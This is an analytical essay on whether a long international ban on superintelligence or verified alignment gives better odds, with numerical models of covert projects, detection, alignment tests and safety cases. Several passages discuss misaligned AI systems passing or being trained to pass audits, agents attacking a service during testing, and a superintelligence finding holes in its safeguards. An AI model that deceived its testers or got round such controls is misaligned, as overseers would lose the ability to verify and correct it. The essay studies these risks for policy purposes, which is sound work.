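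The answer also depends heavily on the lowest probability that anyone considers plausible. The chance that governments will adopt a ban and keep it for decades is about as ambiguous as any political forecast. If the plausible range were 5–85%, the midpoint would still be 45%, but alignment would now be the better choice under maxmin. A ban is also subject to some of the uncertainty about alignment, because if a covert project defeated the ban, the outcome would depend on whether that project's superintelligence was aligned.

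### What the rule does over time

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think ambiguity aversion is a mistake, and they argue this using decisions with more than one step. Suppose a player chooses D, which wins on red or yellow, and then learns that the ball isn't yellow. D now wins only on red, and C only on black. The chance of red could be zero, while the chance of black is at least a third, so the player wants to switch to C. If the player had paid a small fee to be able to choose D, they would end up with C minus the fee, although they could have had C for nothing.

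A player who expected to switch could refuse to find out whether the ball was yellow. That would prevent the switch, but it means avoiding free information to stick to a plan. This is an awkward basis for an argument that verification is valuable.

A player who always sticks to the original plan has a different problem. Suppose paying $3 adds a $10 prize for yellow, and the player must choose between black and red after learning whether the ball is yellow. Under maxmin, a player who paid the $3 plans to bet on red, while one who didn't pay plans to bet on black. If the ball isn't yellow, both face the same choice with the same information, and the one who paid can't recover the $3. Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard it as irrational to choose a bet based on money already lost.

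These objections matter because both routes would involve a series of decisions. Governments might pause, learn something about alignment, and decide again. A rule that could make them reverse a plan halfway through or refuse to look at evidence would be a poor guide.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explain why Ellsberg's choices feel natural. In ordinary life, a stranger who offers a bet with unknown odds may have rigged it, so avoiding such bets is a sensible habit. They think people carry this habit into experiments where nobody can rig anything.

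Superintelligence may be closer to the rigged bet, because a cheating state would hide its work where inspectors were unlikely to search, and a misaligned AI would try to pass its tests. Pessimism about both is justified, but it belongs in the estimate of how often inspectors or auditors would miss something. If someone assumes that 90% of misaligned systems would pass a test, and then also takes the worst case because the system might be deceptive, they have counted the deception twice.

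The dispute remains open. Etner, Jeleva and Tallon (2009), in their survey *Decision theory under uncertainty*, noted that the field was still producing "hot debates". Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *Rejoinder*, concede to the other side that the standard Bayesian approach doesn't explain how people should form beliefs or what makes those beliefs reasonable. This is a serious gap when the subject is superintelligence, because a forecaster can update a 45% probability perfectly and still have no good justification for the original figure.

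It therefore seems reasonable for a government to publish a range of probabilities instead of a single number, and to say it prefers an option that does tolerably well across the whole range. It would have to call this a preference and use equally honest ranges for both routes.

### The value of waiting

A ban is also attractive because governments can lift it later, whereas the release of a superintelligence may be impossible to undo. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyses a similar choice about whether to develop wild land. Keeping an option open has extra value, which economists call quasi-option value, if people can learn something before they have to decide.

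OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrates it with a forest. If the owners leave the forest standing, it will be worth 320 if it turns out to have great ecological value and 60 if it doesn't. If they wait and then clear it for farming, they get 140 in either case. Suppose that the two outcomes are equally likely and that clearing the forest today would be worth 200. The owners have three choices:

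- Clear it now: 200
- Commit to preserving it for good: 0.5 × 320 + 0.5 × 60 = 190
- Wait, find out, and then decide: 0.5 × 320 + 0.5 × 140 = 230

Waiting is worth 30 more than the best immediate commitment. The chance that the forest is valuable was 50% throughout, and the owners compared averages. They did not need to be especially averse to risk or to discount the probability.

A government could reason in the same way about a superintelligence. Suppose it believes the system has an 80% chance of being aligned. It values an aligned superintelligence at 100, a misaligned one at −200, and not building at zero. The expected value of building at once is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40.

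Now suppose the government waits for a test that 95% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones pass, and builds only if the system passes. This plan is worth 0.8 × 0.95 × 100 − 0.2 × 0.10 × 200 = 72, which is 32 more than building at once, before subtracting the losses from delay. If 90% of misaligned systems could pass the test, the plan would be worth 76 − 36 = 40, the same as building at once.

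The OECD chapter makes the general point that delay gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved. Quasi-option value is therefore a good reason for a temporary ban only if people can get better at verifying alignment while the ban lasts. Anyone who believes that alignment can never be verified can't use quasi-option value to argue for a ban.

They can still support an indefinite ban by arguing that the gamble is a bad one. If the government lowered its estimate of alignment from 80% to 60%, building would be worth 60 − 80 = −20, and not building would be better. This argument requires a low probability of alignment or a judgment that failure would be very bad, but no discount for unverifiability.

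Waiting can also do irreversible harm. In the OECD chapter's example of climate policy, money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable, but the climate damage caused by waiting may be irreversible too. During a ban, people would die of diseases that an aligned superintelligence might have cured. A covert project could also build a superintelligence while everyone else waited, which would take the choice away from them. Better training methods would make this more likely each year, so the option to wait would gradually lose value.

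The alignment route also has some option value. A company that makes its models more capable in small steps can stop after any step, as long as it still controls the models and its competitors don't force it to continue. It gives up the option to stop when it releases a system that nobody can switch off. A ban that holds preserves this option for longer.

It is hard to say how large the option value would be. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but this effect mattered considerably less than ordinary disagreements about what the forests were worth. The same could easily be true of superintelligence, where people disagree enormously about how good success would be and how likely failure is.

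### Which discounts count something twice

The table sets out what each reason can justify, and when using it would amount to double counting.

| Reason | What it legitimately changes | When it counts something twice |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | The probability of success | The estimate already assumes that nobody will find or repair a fault |
| Calibration | Confidence in the estimate, and the probability in either direction | Somebody has already shrunk the estimate towards a prior |
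| Ambiguity aversion | The value of an option to a cautious person | The same person also lowers the probability because the odds are unclear |
| Option value | The value of waiting | The same person also treats alignment as less likely because releasing a superintelligence is irreversible |

Success that cannot be verified deserves a lower probability mainly when checking would have led someone to fix a problem. Whether a particular estimate needs lowering depends on how someone arrived at it.

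Two forecasters might each give alignment a 60% chance. One assumes that developers will keep fixing faults before they cause serious harm, as they usually do with current models. If half of her 60 percentage points come from repairs that nobody could make to a superintelligence, she should lower her estimate to 30%. The other already assumed that the first superintelligence would have to work without repairs. He may be too optimistic, but the lack of verification gives him no further reason to lower his estimate.

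A forecaster who gives a ban a 60% chance of success because inspectors would catch most cheats may also have overlooked whether governments will adopt the ban and keep it in force. If she thinks there is only a one-in-three chance that they will, her estimate should be 20%, because inspections only work while a ban is in effect.

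## The two routes compared in a numerical model

Verification is only one of several factors that decide whether a route succeeds, and a small model can show how much each of them matters. The inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured them, so the results are not forecasts.

### The ban route

Count a ban as a success if governments adopt it and nobody builds a superintelligence for T years. Let A be the chance that they adopt it, and v the chance in any year that somebody starts a serious covert project, meaning one that would succeed if nobody stopped it. D is the chance that inspectors find such a project in time, and R is the chance that governments then stop it. A project gets through with probability 1 − DR, so:

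chance of success = A × (1 − v(1 − DR))^T

Suppose that v is 5%, D is 80%, R is 90% and T is 20. Governments find and stop 72% of serious projects, which leaves a 0.05 × 0.28 = 1.4% chance each year that one gets through. An adopted ban then holds for 20 years with probability 0.986^20, or about 75%. If there is a 30% chance of adoption, the chance that a ban is adopted and holds for 20 years is about 23%.

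The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Adopted ban holds | Total, including adoption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 23% |
| No detection (D = 0%) | 36% | 11% |
| D = 49% | 57% | 17% |
| Perfect detection (D = 100%) | 90% | 27% |
| Weak response (R = 50%) | 54% | 16% |
| Few cheats (v = 1%) | 95% | 28% |
| Many cheats (v = 20%) | 32% | 9% |
| Longer ban (T = 50) | 49% | 15% |
| Likelier adoption (A = 60%) | 75% | 45% |

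With these inputs, adoption matters more than monitoring. Going from no detection to perfect detection adds 16 percentage points, while doubling the chance of adoption adds 23. The total can't exceed 30% even with perfect detection unless A, the chance of adoption, rises. Better detection also adds little when the response is weak. If governments stop only half of the projects they find, perfect detection raises the total from 16% to 18%.

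The 49% in the table is the best first-day chance of timely discovery that the countries in Gan's game would pay for. The share of chips that inspectors can track is much higher, but it is a poor guide to D because a covert project would use the chips they can't track. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, traces a widely quoted estimate of this share, 98.5%, to the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2040*. The share is more useful for estimating v, because it limits how large a hidden project can be. The AI Futures Project calculates that it would take more than a decade to turn the other 1.5% into a decisive advantage, which is reassuring for a ten-year ban but less so for a 20-year one.

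The formula understates the value of monitoring because it treats v as fixed, when inspectors also deter some cheats. If v were 15% without inspections instead of 5%, an adopted ban would have only a 4% chance of lasting 20 years without them, and the total would be about 1% rather than 11%. Governments may also refuse to sign a ban they can't check, in which case removing the inspectors would lower A too. A campaigner who has to choose between a slightly better inspection scheme and a much better chance of adoption should probably still choose adoption, but that doesn't justify a ban without inspectors.

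Nobody has a good estimate of v either. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, describes about 100 role-playing exercises on the arrival of powerful AI. About four ended with most of the world's data centres shut down under an international agreement while the United States, China or both secretly carried on with a few smuggled chips. These were games, so they are no guide to how often real governments would cheat, but the players evidently found cheating natural.

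### The alignment route

Take the earlier example of an alignment test, in which half of the candidate systems are aligned and 95% of those pass, and let q be the share of misaligned ones that also pass. Now suppose that developers withhold any system that fails and replace it with a new, independent attempt. The chance that the first system they release is aligned is:

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × q) = 0.95 / (0.95 + q)

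As before, this is about 51% with the bad test (q = 90%) and 90% with the good one (q = 10%). Verification matters much more here than it did for the ban, partly because the model has no adoption step for this route. Companies are already trying to build a superintelligence and don't need a treaty to start.

The share of candidates that are aligned before testing matters at least as much as the quality of the test. If only 5% of candidates were aligned, the first system released would be aligned about 5% of the time with the bad test and 33% of the time with the good one. Developers using the good test would also need seven attempts on average to get a pass, compared with about two when half of the candidates are aligned.

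The formula assumes that a failed system does no harm while developers test it, and that no competitor releases an untested system in the meantime. Both assumptions are optimistic, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a company that starts over gives its rivals time to overtake it.

### Training a system until it passes

A developer under pressure can keep the failed system and train it until it passes, which is cheaper than starting again. The formula's assumption of independence then no longer holds.

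If 1,000 projects use the good test, 475 of the 500 aligned systems and 50 of the 500 misaligned ones pass at first. In this example, the other 25 aligned systems pass after a little more training, leaving 450 misaligned systems that failed. If retraining makes a third of these aligned and only teaches the rest to pass, developers will release 650 aligned systems and 350 misaligned ones, so a released system is aligned 65% of the time instead of 90%. Of the 500 systems that started out misaligned, 350 have passed without being fixed, so q has in effect risen from 10% to 70%.

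Retraining does some good in this example, since it fixes 150 systems. But to do as well as independent attempts, it would have to fix about nine in ten of the systems it gets through the test. Developers could use a second test to check whether it does, as long as they never train against that test, even when the results are bad.

Starting from scratch may not give independent attempts either. In an extreme case, half of all training methods always produce aligned systems and the other half always produce misaligned ones. A developer who keeps using a bad method has a 65% chance of getting a misaligned system past the good test within ten attempts, and will eventually succeed. If every developer keeps trying until a system passes, only half of the released systems will be aligned, however low q is.

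That developer should have changed the method after the first failure. A bad method fails this test 90% of the time and a good one 5% of the time, so a single failure raises the chance that the method is bad from 50% to 95%. Kokotajlo expects developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps redo some training runs with a different design. He doubts they can do all this in a few months. Companies in a close race would find it hard to take that time, so a slower race could lower q even if nobody invented a better test.

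### Where the routes tie

Suppose that people must pick one route and that a failed campaign for a ban leaves them with nothing. The routes tie when A × 75% equals the chance that the first released system is aligned. The table gives this tie point for four values of q. The middle two values come from Sheshadri and colleagues' work, in which auditors missed 78% of planted behaviours in the hardest models and 42% across all models with the best tool. Planted behaviours may not resemble natural ones, so these two rows are only slightly less speculative than the others.

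| Misaligned systems that pass (q) | First release is aligned | Adoption chance needed for a tie | Success if people try for a ban first (A = 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 51% | 68% | 59% |
| 78% | 55% | 73% | 61% |
| 42% | 69% | 92% | 71% |
| 10% | 90% | None is high enough | 86% |

With the bad test, a ban is the better choice only if it has at least a 68% chance of adoption. With the good test, a ban is the worse choice even if governments are certain to adopt it, because it holds only 75% of the time. The same is true whenever q is below about 31%.

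These ties depend heavily on the assumption that half of the candidates are aligned. If someone thinks only 5% are, they would prefer the ban over the bad test if the ban had more than a 7% chance of adoption, and over the good test if it had more than a 44% chance. So people who disagree about the two routes may agree about how well anyone can verify alignment but disagree about how often AI systems turn out aligned.

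### Trying for a ban first

Having to choose one route for good is unrealistic. If governments refuse to adopt a ban, companies can still try to build an aligned superintelligence. Let H be the chance that an adopted ban holds and L the chance that the alignment route succeeds. If the failed campaign does no harm:

chance of success = A × H + (1 − A) × L

With A at 30% and q at 90%, this is 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.51, or about 59%, compared with 51% for people who never try for a ban. The last column of the table gives the other values.

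Trying for a ban adds A × (H − L) to the chance of success, so A determines how much the attempt helps but not whether it does. Even a ban with a 5% chance of adoption is worth trying for if an adopted ban would be better than the alternative and the attempt itself has no drawbacks. The objection that a ban will never happen is therefore weaker on its own than it seems. With the good test, though, trying for a ban lowers the chance of success from 90% to 86%, because adoption would replace a 90% chance with a 75% one.

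In these figures, a ban is a complete failure if a covert project defeats it. If that project's superintelligence were as likely to be aligned as anyone else's, the 59% would rise to 62%. A secret project in a hurry would probably be less careful than others, though.

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, treat the problem similarly. They describe four layers of protection: technical barriers that stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, a ban, aligned goals, and oversight that reliably catches and disables dangerous systems. Humanity survives if any one of them works. They estimate each layer's chance of working assuming the earlier ones have failed, and they stress that survival depends on whether the layers fail independently. They also look a few thousand years ahead. At a constant 1.4% annual risk of failure, a ban has even odds of lasting 49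 years and almost no chance of lasting a thousand.

The ban and alignment routes may well fail in the same cases. Governments cautious enough to adopt a ban would probably also have supervised their AI companies well without one. Suppose that, in the 30% of cases where governments would agree to a ban, the alignment route would have worked 70% of the time. To keep the overall average at 51%, it must work only 43% of the time in the other cases. This lowers the chance of success from trying for a ban from 59% to 53%, because governments agree to the ban mostly where alignment was already more likely to work.

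### When an attempt at a ban does harm

A failed campaign for a ban could also lower the chance of alignment. Careful companies might slow down in expectation of a treaty while reckless ones carried on, or failed negotiations might leave governments more suspicious of each other. With A at 30% and q at 90%, trying for a ban stops being worthwhile if failure would lower the chance of alignment by more than about 10 percentage points, from 51% to 41%. If A is only 5%, a drop of 1.3 points is enough to make the attempt not worthwhile. Advocates of a ban that is unlikely to be adopted therefore have to be much more confident that failure would be harmless.

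Failed negotiations could also leave something useful, such as a register of chips or a domestic law. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before asking China to match it, partly because he believes China's progress depends so heavily on America's that slowing America's would slow China's too. Under that plan, the alignment route would have more time than it has now, even if negotiations failed.

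The formula leaves out the possibility that governments adopt a ban and later abandon it openly. Hamamoto reports that Alexander considers the collapse of the deal the biggest risk to Plan A. Alexander points out that the START nuclear treaties lasted for decades before the last one expired in 2026, but the Iran nuclear deal lasted barely two years. If there is a 3% chance each year that somebody abandons the ban, an adopted ban has a 41% chance of holding for 20 years, a 40% chance of open collapse and a 19% chance of defeat by a covert project.

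Whether the ban is worth adopting then depends on what happens if it collapses. If the alignment route still had a 51% chance of success after a collapse, adopting the ban would lead to success 62% of the time, which is better than never adopting it. But if the collapse led to a reckless race with less than a 26% chance of success, it would have been better not to adopt the ban.

The race may be worse if it follows a failed deal. Kokotajlo warns that countries that kept adding chips during a deal and then broke it might race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. In one of his exercises, governments restricted compute without making research transparent. They made little progress on alignment, a new American administration ended the restrictions several years later, and a misaligned AI took over. To prevent a race with more compute, he proposes that new data centres be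 destroyed if the deal breaks down, so that everyone returns to roughly where they started. A ban that stops the production of new chips would avoid much of this problem.

### Unequal costs of failure

So far every success has counted the same, and so has every failure. With the earlier values of 100 for an aligned superintelligence, −200 for a misaligned one and zero for none, releasing the first system that passes the bad test is worth 51 − 97 = −46, so a ban that holds is much better. With the good test, release is worth 90 − 19 = 71, and even a perfect ban looks much worse. Release and a perfect ban are equally good when q is 47.5%, which is close to the 42% that auditors missed with the best tool. A modest error in estimating q could therefore reverse the decision.

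Valuing a held ban at zero may be too generous. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the years before superintelligence may be unusually dangerous because of engineered pandemics or wars between great powers, and that superintelligence might end some of these risks. A 0.5% annual chance of such a catastrophe would add up to about 10% over 20 years and lower the chance that an adopted ban held without one from 75% to 68%. On the other hand, a value of −200 may be far too mild for human extinction. At −1,000, developers should release a system only if it is at least 91% likely to be aligned, and even the good test doesn't quite provide that much confidence.

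### What other people estimate

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI will kill everyone, and published figures are best guesses. The AI Futures Project's figures are the most useful for comparing routes because they cover several plans. Hamamoto reports them from a supplement to *AI 2040* by Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's six authors. The outcome figures are Lifland's medians, given that somebody attempts each plan from early 2029. The last column is the range of five authors' estimates of how likely each plan is to happen.

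| Plan | Avoids a misaligned takeover | Leads to a great future | Happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown with transparent research | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China and spend the lead on safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

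Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, though he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B, C and D. The authors' estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D run from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Ryan Greenblatt), a range almost as wide as the gap between Plans A and D in the table.

Plan A ends with somebody building a superintelligence, so its 72% covers the success of both the slowdown and the alignment work. That makes it not comparable with the 75% chance that an adopted ban holds. The table has no figure for Plan S, the indefinite shutdown closest to a pure ban. The authors think that even a well-implemented shutdown could plausibly collapse within about a decade, which would mean a much higher annual risk than 1.4%.

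Other estimates from the same group are based on different definitions. According to 80,000 Hours, the group gives a 5–20% chance to Plan A "or something like it", which is a broader category than Plan A alone. Kokotajlo cites a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A, while the group's individual estimates of avoiding a misaligned takeover under that plan are 70–81%, which implies a 19–30% risk. Kokotajlo's figure may be lower because total catastrophe is a narrower category than takeover, or because he assumed that governments would carry out the plan well.

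Suppose the only alternative to Plan A is a race, and let A be the chance that the plan happens. With Lifland's figures, the earlier formula puts the chance of avoiding a takeover after trying for the plan at A × 72% + (1 − A) × 25%. That is 26% if A is 3% and 32% if A is 15%. The plan would add 47 percentage points if it happened, but trying for it adds only one to seven because it probably won't happen. In the earlier example, the danger of an open collapse cancels out the benefit of adopting a ban when a race has a 26% chance of avoiding a takeover, which is just above Lifland's 25%.

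Surveys are harder to use. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers and notes that their 10% figure can't be converted to an annual risk because the question set no date. A ban's chance of success means little without a stated time period, so the two kinds of figure shouldn't be compared.

Even with a date, a hidden assumption can decide the result. Gan starts from figures in one of the AI Futures Project's worked examples, a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and about 40% if the government caps each company's risk. He then simulates two countries that both pause for 24 months while they continue safety research. With the same pause and research, the chance of catastrophe is 7% if the first country to build an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field ends the danger for both, and 79% if the second country carries on and has to get through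 its own dangerous period.

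## How anyone would know when a ban could end

The ban in the numerical model ends after 20 years. A real ban would end when somebody decided that it was safe to build a superintelligence, and they would need the same evidence of alignment that developers lack today. Critics therefore object that a temporary ban only postpones the verification problem, because nobody could know when to lift it if nobody can know whether a superintelligence is aligned until it is too late.

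A ban does postpone the judgement of whether a superintelligence is aligned, but the delay can help if people learn more about alignment in the meantime. Anyone who thinks alignment will never become easier to verify could not honestly justify ending the ban.

### What the proposals require

In October 2025 the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a ban with no set end date, which would stay in force until two conditions are met: broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably", and strong public support. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, stressed that this was a call for a global ban rather than a temporary pause.

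The Statement does not specify who would judge whether a broad scientific consensus exists, which scientists count, or how many could dissent. Public support is easier to measure. A comment on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a poll in which 64% of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI before it was proven safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. A poll can show whether people accept a risk, which matters because they would all bear it, but not how large the risk is.

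Scher and colleagues suggest more specific conditions. They want alignment research to have a track record of solving problems for years, an established consensus that its methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project to build it. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The track record is probably the most useful condition, because outsiders could check it. But it would come from weaker systems, so it would still be uncertain whether the methods work on a superintelligence.

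The draft treaty has unlimited duration, and amending it would require a consensus of its Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. Other countries could recommend changes but would have no vote. The parties would hold a review conference every three years. The Council could phase out the ban by letting the treaty's technical body raise the compute limits in stages. A country could leave on its own after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment.

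Plan A, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, pauses AI at the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s and resumes development towards superintelligence in 2040. That date is easy to verify, but it is no evidence of safety. Plan A doesn't seem to rely on the date alone. In the online discussion of the scenario, an AI Futures Project author defended open publication of research partly because the public needs it to assess safety cases. A commenter there said the plan's duration is limited because its authors expect the treaty to fall apart eventually. If they are right, a ban that waits for perfect evidence may collapse before anyone has it.

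### Deciding too early or too late

Suppose again that an aligned superintelligence is worth 100, a misaligned one is worth −200, and having none is worth zero. If governments lift the ban and the superintelligence is misaligned, they end up with −200 and can't reverse their decision.

Governments that wrongly keep the ban can reconsider at the next review. Over three years, at the model's 1.4% annual risk, there is about a 4% chance that a covert project builds a superintelligence first. If that superintelligence is misaligned, the result is a loss of 200 instead of a gain of 100, so waiting reduces the expected value by 0.04 × 300, or about 12. This excludes the benefits people miss during those three years.

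Because the harms are this unequal, it makes sense that the draft treaty continues unless both powers agree to change it. But a government that had fallen behind in AI could withhold its agreement for reasons unrelated to safety, and the harm from delay would reach about 74 after twenty years of wrong refusals.

Each review also creates a risk of approving a misaligned system. A 20-year ban would have six reviews before its final year. If each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly lifting the ban, there would be a 26% chance that at least one did. That is close to the 25% chance that a covert project defeats the ban, so treaty designers should take as much care over the exit test as over inspections.

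### Safety cases

A safety case could turn a vague condition such as "safely and controllably" into a structured argument that people can examine. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that safety-critical industries have long used such cases. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring them for frontier training.

A requirement that applies before training makes sense for a superintelligence, which could be dangerous as soon as it exists. Scher and colleagues similarly limit training because, once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments also have to control every use of it. The drawback is that developers can't test a system before they have trained it, so their case would have to rely on weaker models and on predictions about how the new one will differ.

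*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) sketches how this could work internationally. A developer would submit its plans for training, testing, controlling and using a system, and an international body would approve or reject them. Inspectors could re-run parts of the training to check the developer had followed the plan. They could also keep the model's weights in a few secure data centres and watch the safeguards operate there. They would also have to make sure nobody else was developing AI without an approved plan.

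Scher and Thiergart think this would probably succeed once the technology was ready, but they add that the cases still have to be good.

OpenAI has already had to decide when to end much smaller pauses. According to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. This approach might not work for a superintelligence, because its first failure could leave nobody able to build new tests.

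In August 2026 OpenAI also paused many workloads involving its Astra models until they met a stricter security standard. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error, while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Staff can check whether a workload has moved to a more secure system. Deciding how much more evidence of alignment is enough is much harder, and OpenAI was judging its own work.

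### A system more capable than its assessors

Scher and Thiergart list four kinds of argument that a safety case can use:

- *Inability:* the system isn't capable of causing a catastrophe.
- *Control:* the safeguards around it would prevent one.
- *Trustworthiness:* it could cause one but will behave well.
- *Deference:* trustworthy AI advisers say that it is safe.

Nobody could honestly argue that a superintelligence is unable to cause a catastrophe, because the draft treaty defines it as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Controlling the system with safeguards might work for a narrow use, such as proving theorems in a sealed facility, but the system would be better at finding holes in the safeguards than the people who designed them. An argument that the system is trustworthy has to show that it is aligned, which can be verified only to a limited extent in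 advance.

Deference is the only one of the four designed for assessors who can't judge the system themselves. People would verify a weaker AI, which would help them verify a stronger one, and so on up to a superintelligence. Suppose the process takes ten steps, and each has a 95% chance of being sound if all the earlier ones were. The whole chain then has about a 60% chance of being sound. At 99% per step, the chance would be about 90%, but nobody knows how to measure the reliability of a step that accurately.

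Assessors don't always have to be as capable as the system they are assessing. A mathematician can check a proof that she could never have found. A safety case might cover a superintelligence if the system's designers made the critical parts simple enough for less capable assessors to check, but nobody has shown how to do that. Without such a design, assessors should be suspicious of a persuasive case, especially if AIs helped to write it.

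Each safety case applies to a particular use, so a case for using an AI in the developer's own research wouldn't justify letting it run a pharmaceutical company. This would make the decision to end a ban easier, because governments could lift it one use at a time, beginning with the uses that give the system the least power. They would still have to keep a system approved for one use from escaping into others.

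### How much a delay has to achieve

In the numerical model, a 20-year ban has a 75% chance of holding once governments adopt it, and the alignment route with the bad test has a 51% chance of success. If people attempt alignment only after the ban, they succeed only if the ban holds and the attempt then works. Delay therefore improves on going ahead now if:

0.75 × later chance of alignment > 0.51

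The later chance has to be above about 68%. Longer bans have to achieve more, because they have more time to fail:

| Length of ban | Chance that it holds | Later chance of alignment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 93% | 55% |
| 10 years | 87% | 59% |
| 20 years | 75% | 68% |
| 30 years | 66% | 78% |
| 50 years | 49% | None is high enough |

If a ban lasted more than about 47 years, even certain alignment at the end wouldn't make up for the risk along the way. If a covert project's superintelligence had a 25% chance of being aligned, the chance of alignment needed to justify a 20-year ban would drop from 68% to 60%. The comparison also leaves out the value of the years people live through before a failure.

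People could use the same arithmetic to decide when to stop waiting. Waiting another year loses about 1.4% of the chance of success they have reached. If they put the chance of alignment at 70%, another year is worthwhile only if it adds at least about one percentage point. This rule assumes that somebody will eventually build a superintelligence. If failure would be bad enough, never building one could still be the better choice.

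Better tests could produce the rise to 68% if they cut the share of misaligned systems that pass from 90% to about 44%. With the best tool in AuditBench, auditors already did slightly better than that on average, but they did much worse on the hardest models. These results may not carry over to a superintelligence.

Developers could also get better at building aligned systems. If the bad test never improved, the share of candidates that are aligned before testing would have to rise from 50% to 67%. Designs that people can inspect might help with both building and testing, since engineers would find faults earlier and auditors would miss fewer. Moderate progress on each would be enough, for example if 60% of candidates were aligned and the test passed two-thirds of the misaligned ones.

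Time without competitors would help in a different way, by letting developers start again after a failed test. In the earlier example with the good test, starting again raised the chance of alignment from 65% to 90%. If the ban has a 75% chance of holding, the combined chance is 68%, only slightly better than the 65% without a ban. The advantage would also disappear if every company started racing on the day the ban ended, which is a good reason for the single monitored project that Scher and colleagues suggest.

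A ban could also slow alignment research. If it froze AI near today's level, researchers would spend decades studying old models that may have little in common with a superintelligence. Plan A would give them expert-level AIs to study. Some researchers hope that such AIs could also do safety research, perhaps completing in one year what would take humanity ten. Scher and colleagues think this might work for a sufficiently cautious developer, but call it an irresponsible gamble, because early AIs may be misaligned or unable to solve the alignment problem. Allowing more capable AIs during a ban also means that anyone who broke it would need less further progress to build a superintelligence.

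### Whether alignment is ever solved

Großmann rejects the idea that a ban could end when alignment is solved. He quotes MIRI's demand to stop AI development "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved", and objects that this treats alignment as something people can finish. Even a system that met its target when tested would later encounter new people, institutions and other AIs.

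Großmann also argues that a group of individually aligned systems may not be aligned as a whole. He describes an experiment in which researchers built organisations of several AI agents from models trained to follow the written principles of Anthropic's Claude. The organisations achieved business goals better than single agents did but followed the ethical principles less well. Großmann admits that none of the studies he cites established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. His point about scale does not depend on perfect alignment, since a system that fails once in a million uses will fail about 1,000 times in a billion.

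A defender of a temporary ban can accept most of this. Lifting the ban requires only enough confidence that a particular system won't cause a catastrophe and that people will still be able to correct it, not a permanent solution to every problem with AI. Governments could then approve the system for a limited period, monitor it, and renew or withdraw approval. This is close to what Großmann recommends, since he prefers continuous monitoring to one-time certification. He replies that in a complex society nobody can identify all the routes to catastrophe in advance.

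That is a reason to keep approvals narrow, but not a reason to think none could ever be justified. The defender's reply does depend on people being able to withdraw the approval, so assessors would have to judge correctly the first time whether the system accepts correction.

Großmann also worries that waiting for an alignment solution that may never come will delay measures that society needs now. Governments can work on those measures during a ban, but they would have to fund them separately from alignment research and not assume that solving alignment will make them unnecessary.

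### A ban without an end

An indefinite ban needs no test for when to end it, and it may appeal to people who doubt that alignment is enough. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the main danger is the power a superintelligence would give people. An aligned system might refuse to design a deadly virus, but someone could remove its safeguards or build a version without any. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that making an openly available model much more helpful for producing pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars. If Nielsen is right, even a perfect safety case for one system wouldn't justify lifting a ban. Governments would also need a way to stop dangerous versions from spreading, as Scher and colleagues recognise in their conditions.

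A much longer ban might let people become wiser before they decide. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter wanted to use the extra decades to raise human intelligence. An AI Futures Project author replied that raising it across most of the population would be almost impossible within 30 years and still very unlikely within 60. The ban would probably have failed by then, according to the model's figures. Nielsen thinks enhancing people could add to the danger, because more capable people would find it easier to create destructive technologies.

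An indefinite ban would deny people most of the benefits a superintelligence could bring. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, explaining that a temporary pause is meant to make those benefits safe to have. Some would survive a ban, because the draft treaty allows exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses that its technical body considers safe.

Inspectors would also have to keep succeeding for as long as anyone could build a superintelligence. For a ban to have a 75% chance of lasting a century, the annual risk of it failing would have to fall from 1.4% to about 0.3%. If serious covert projects started at the model's rate of 5% a year, governments would have to find and stop 94% of them, compared with 72% at the 1.4% risk.

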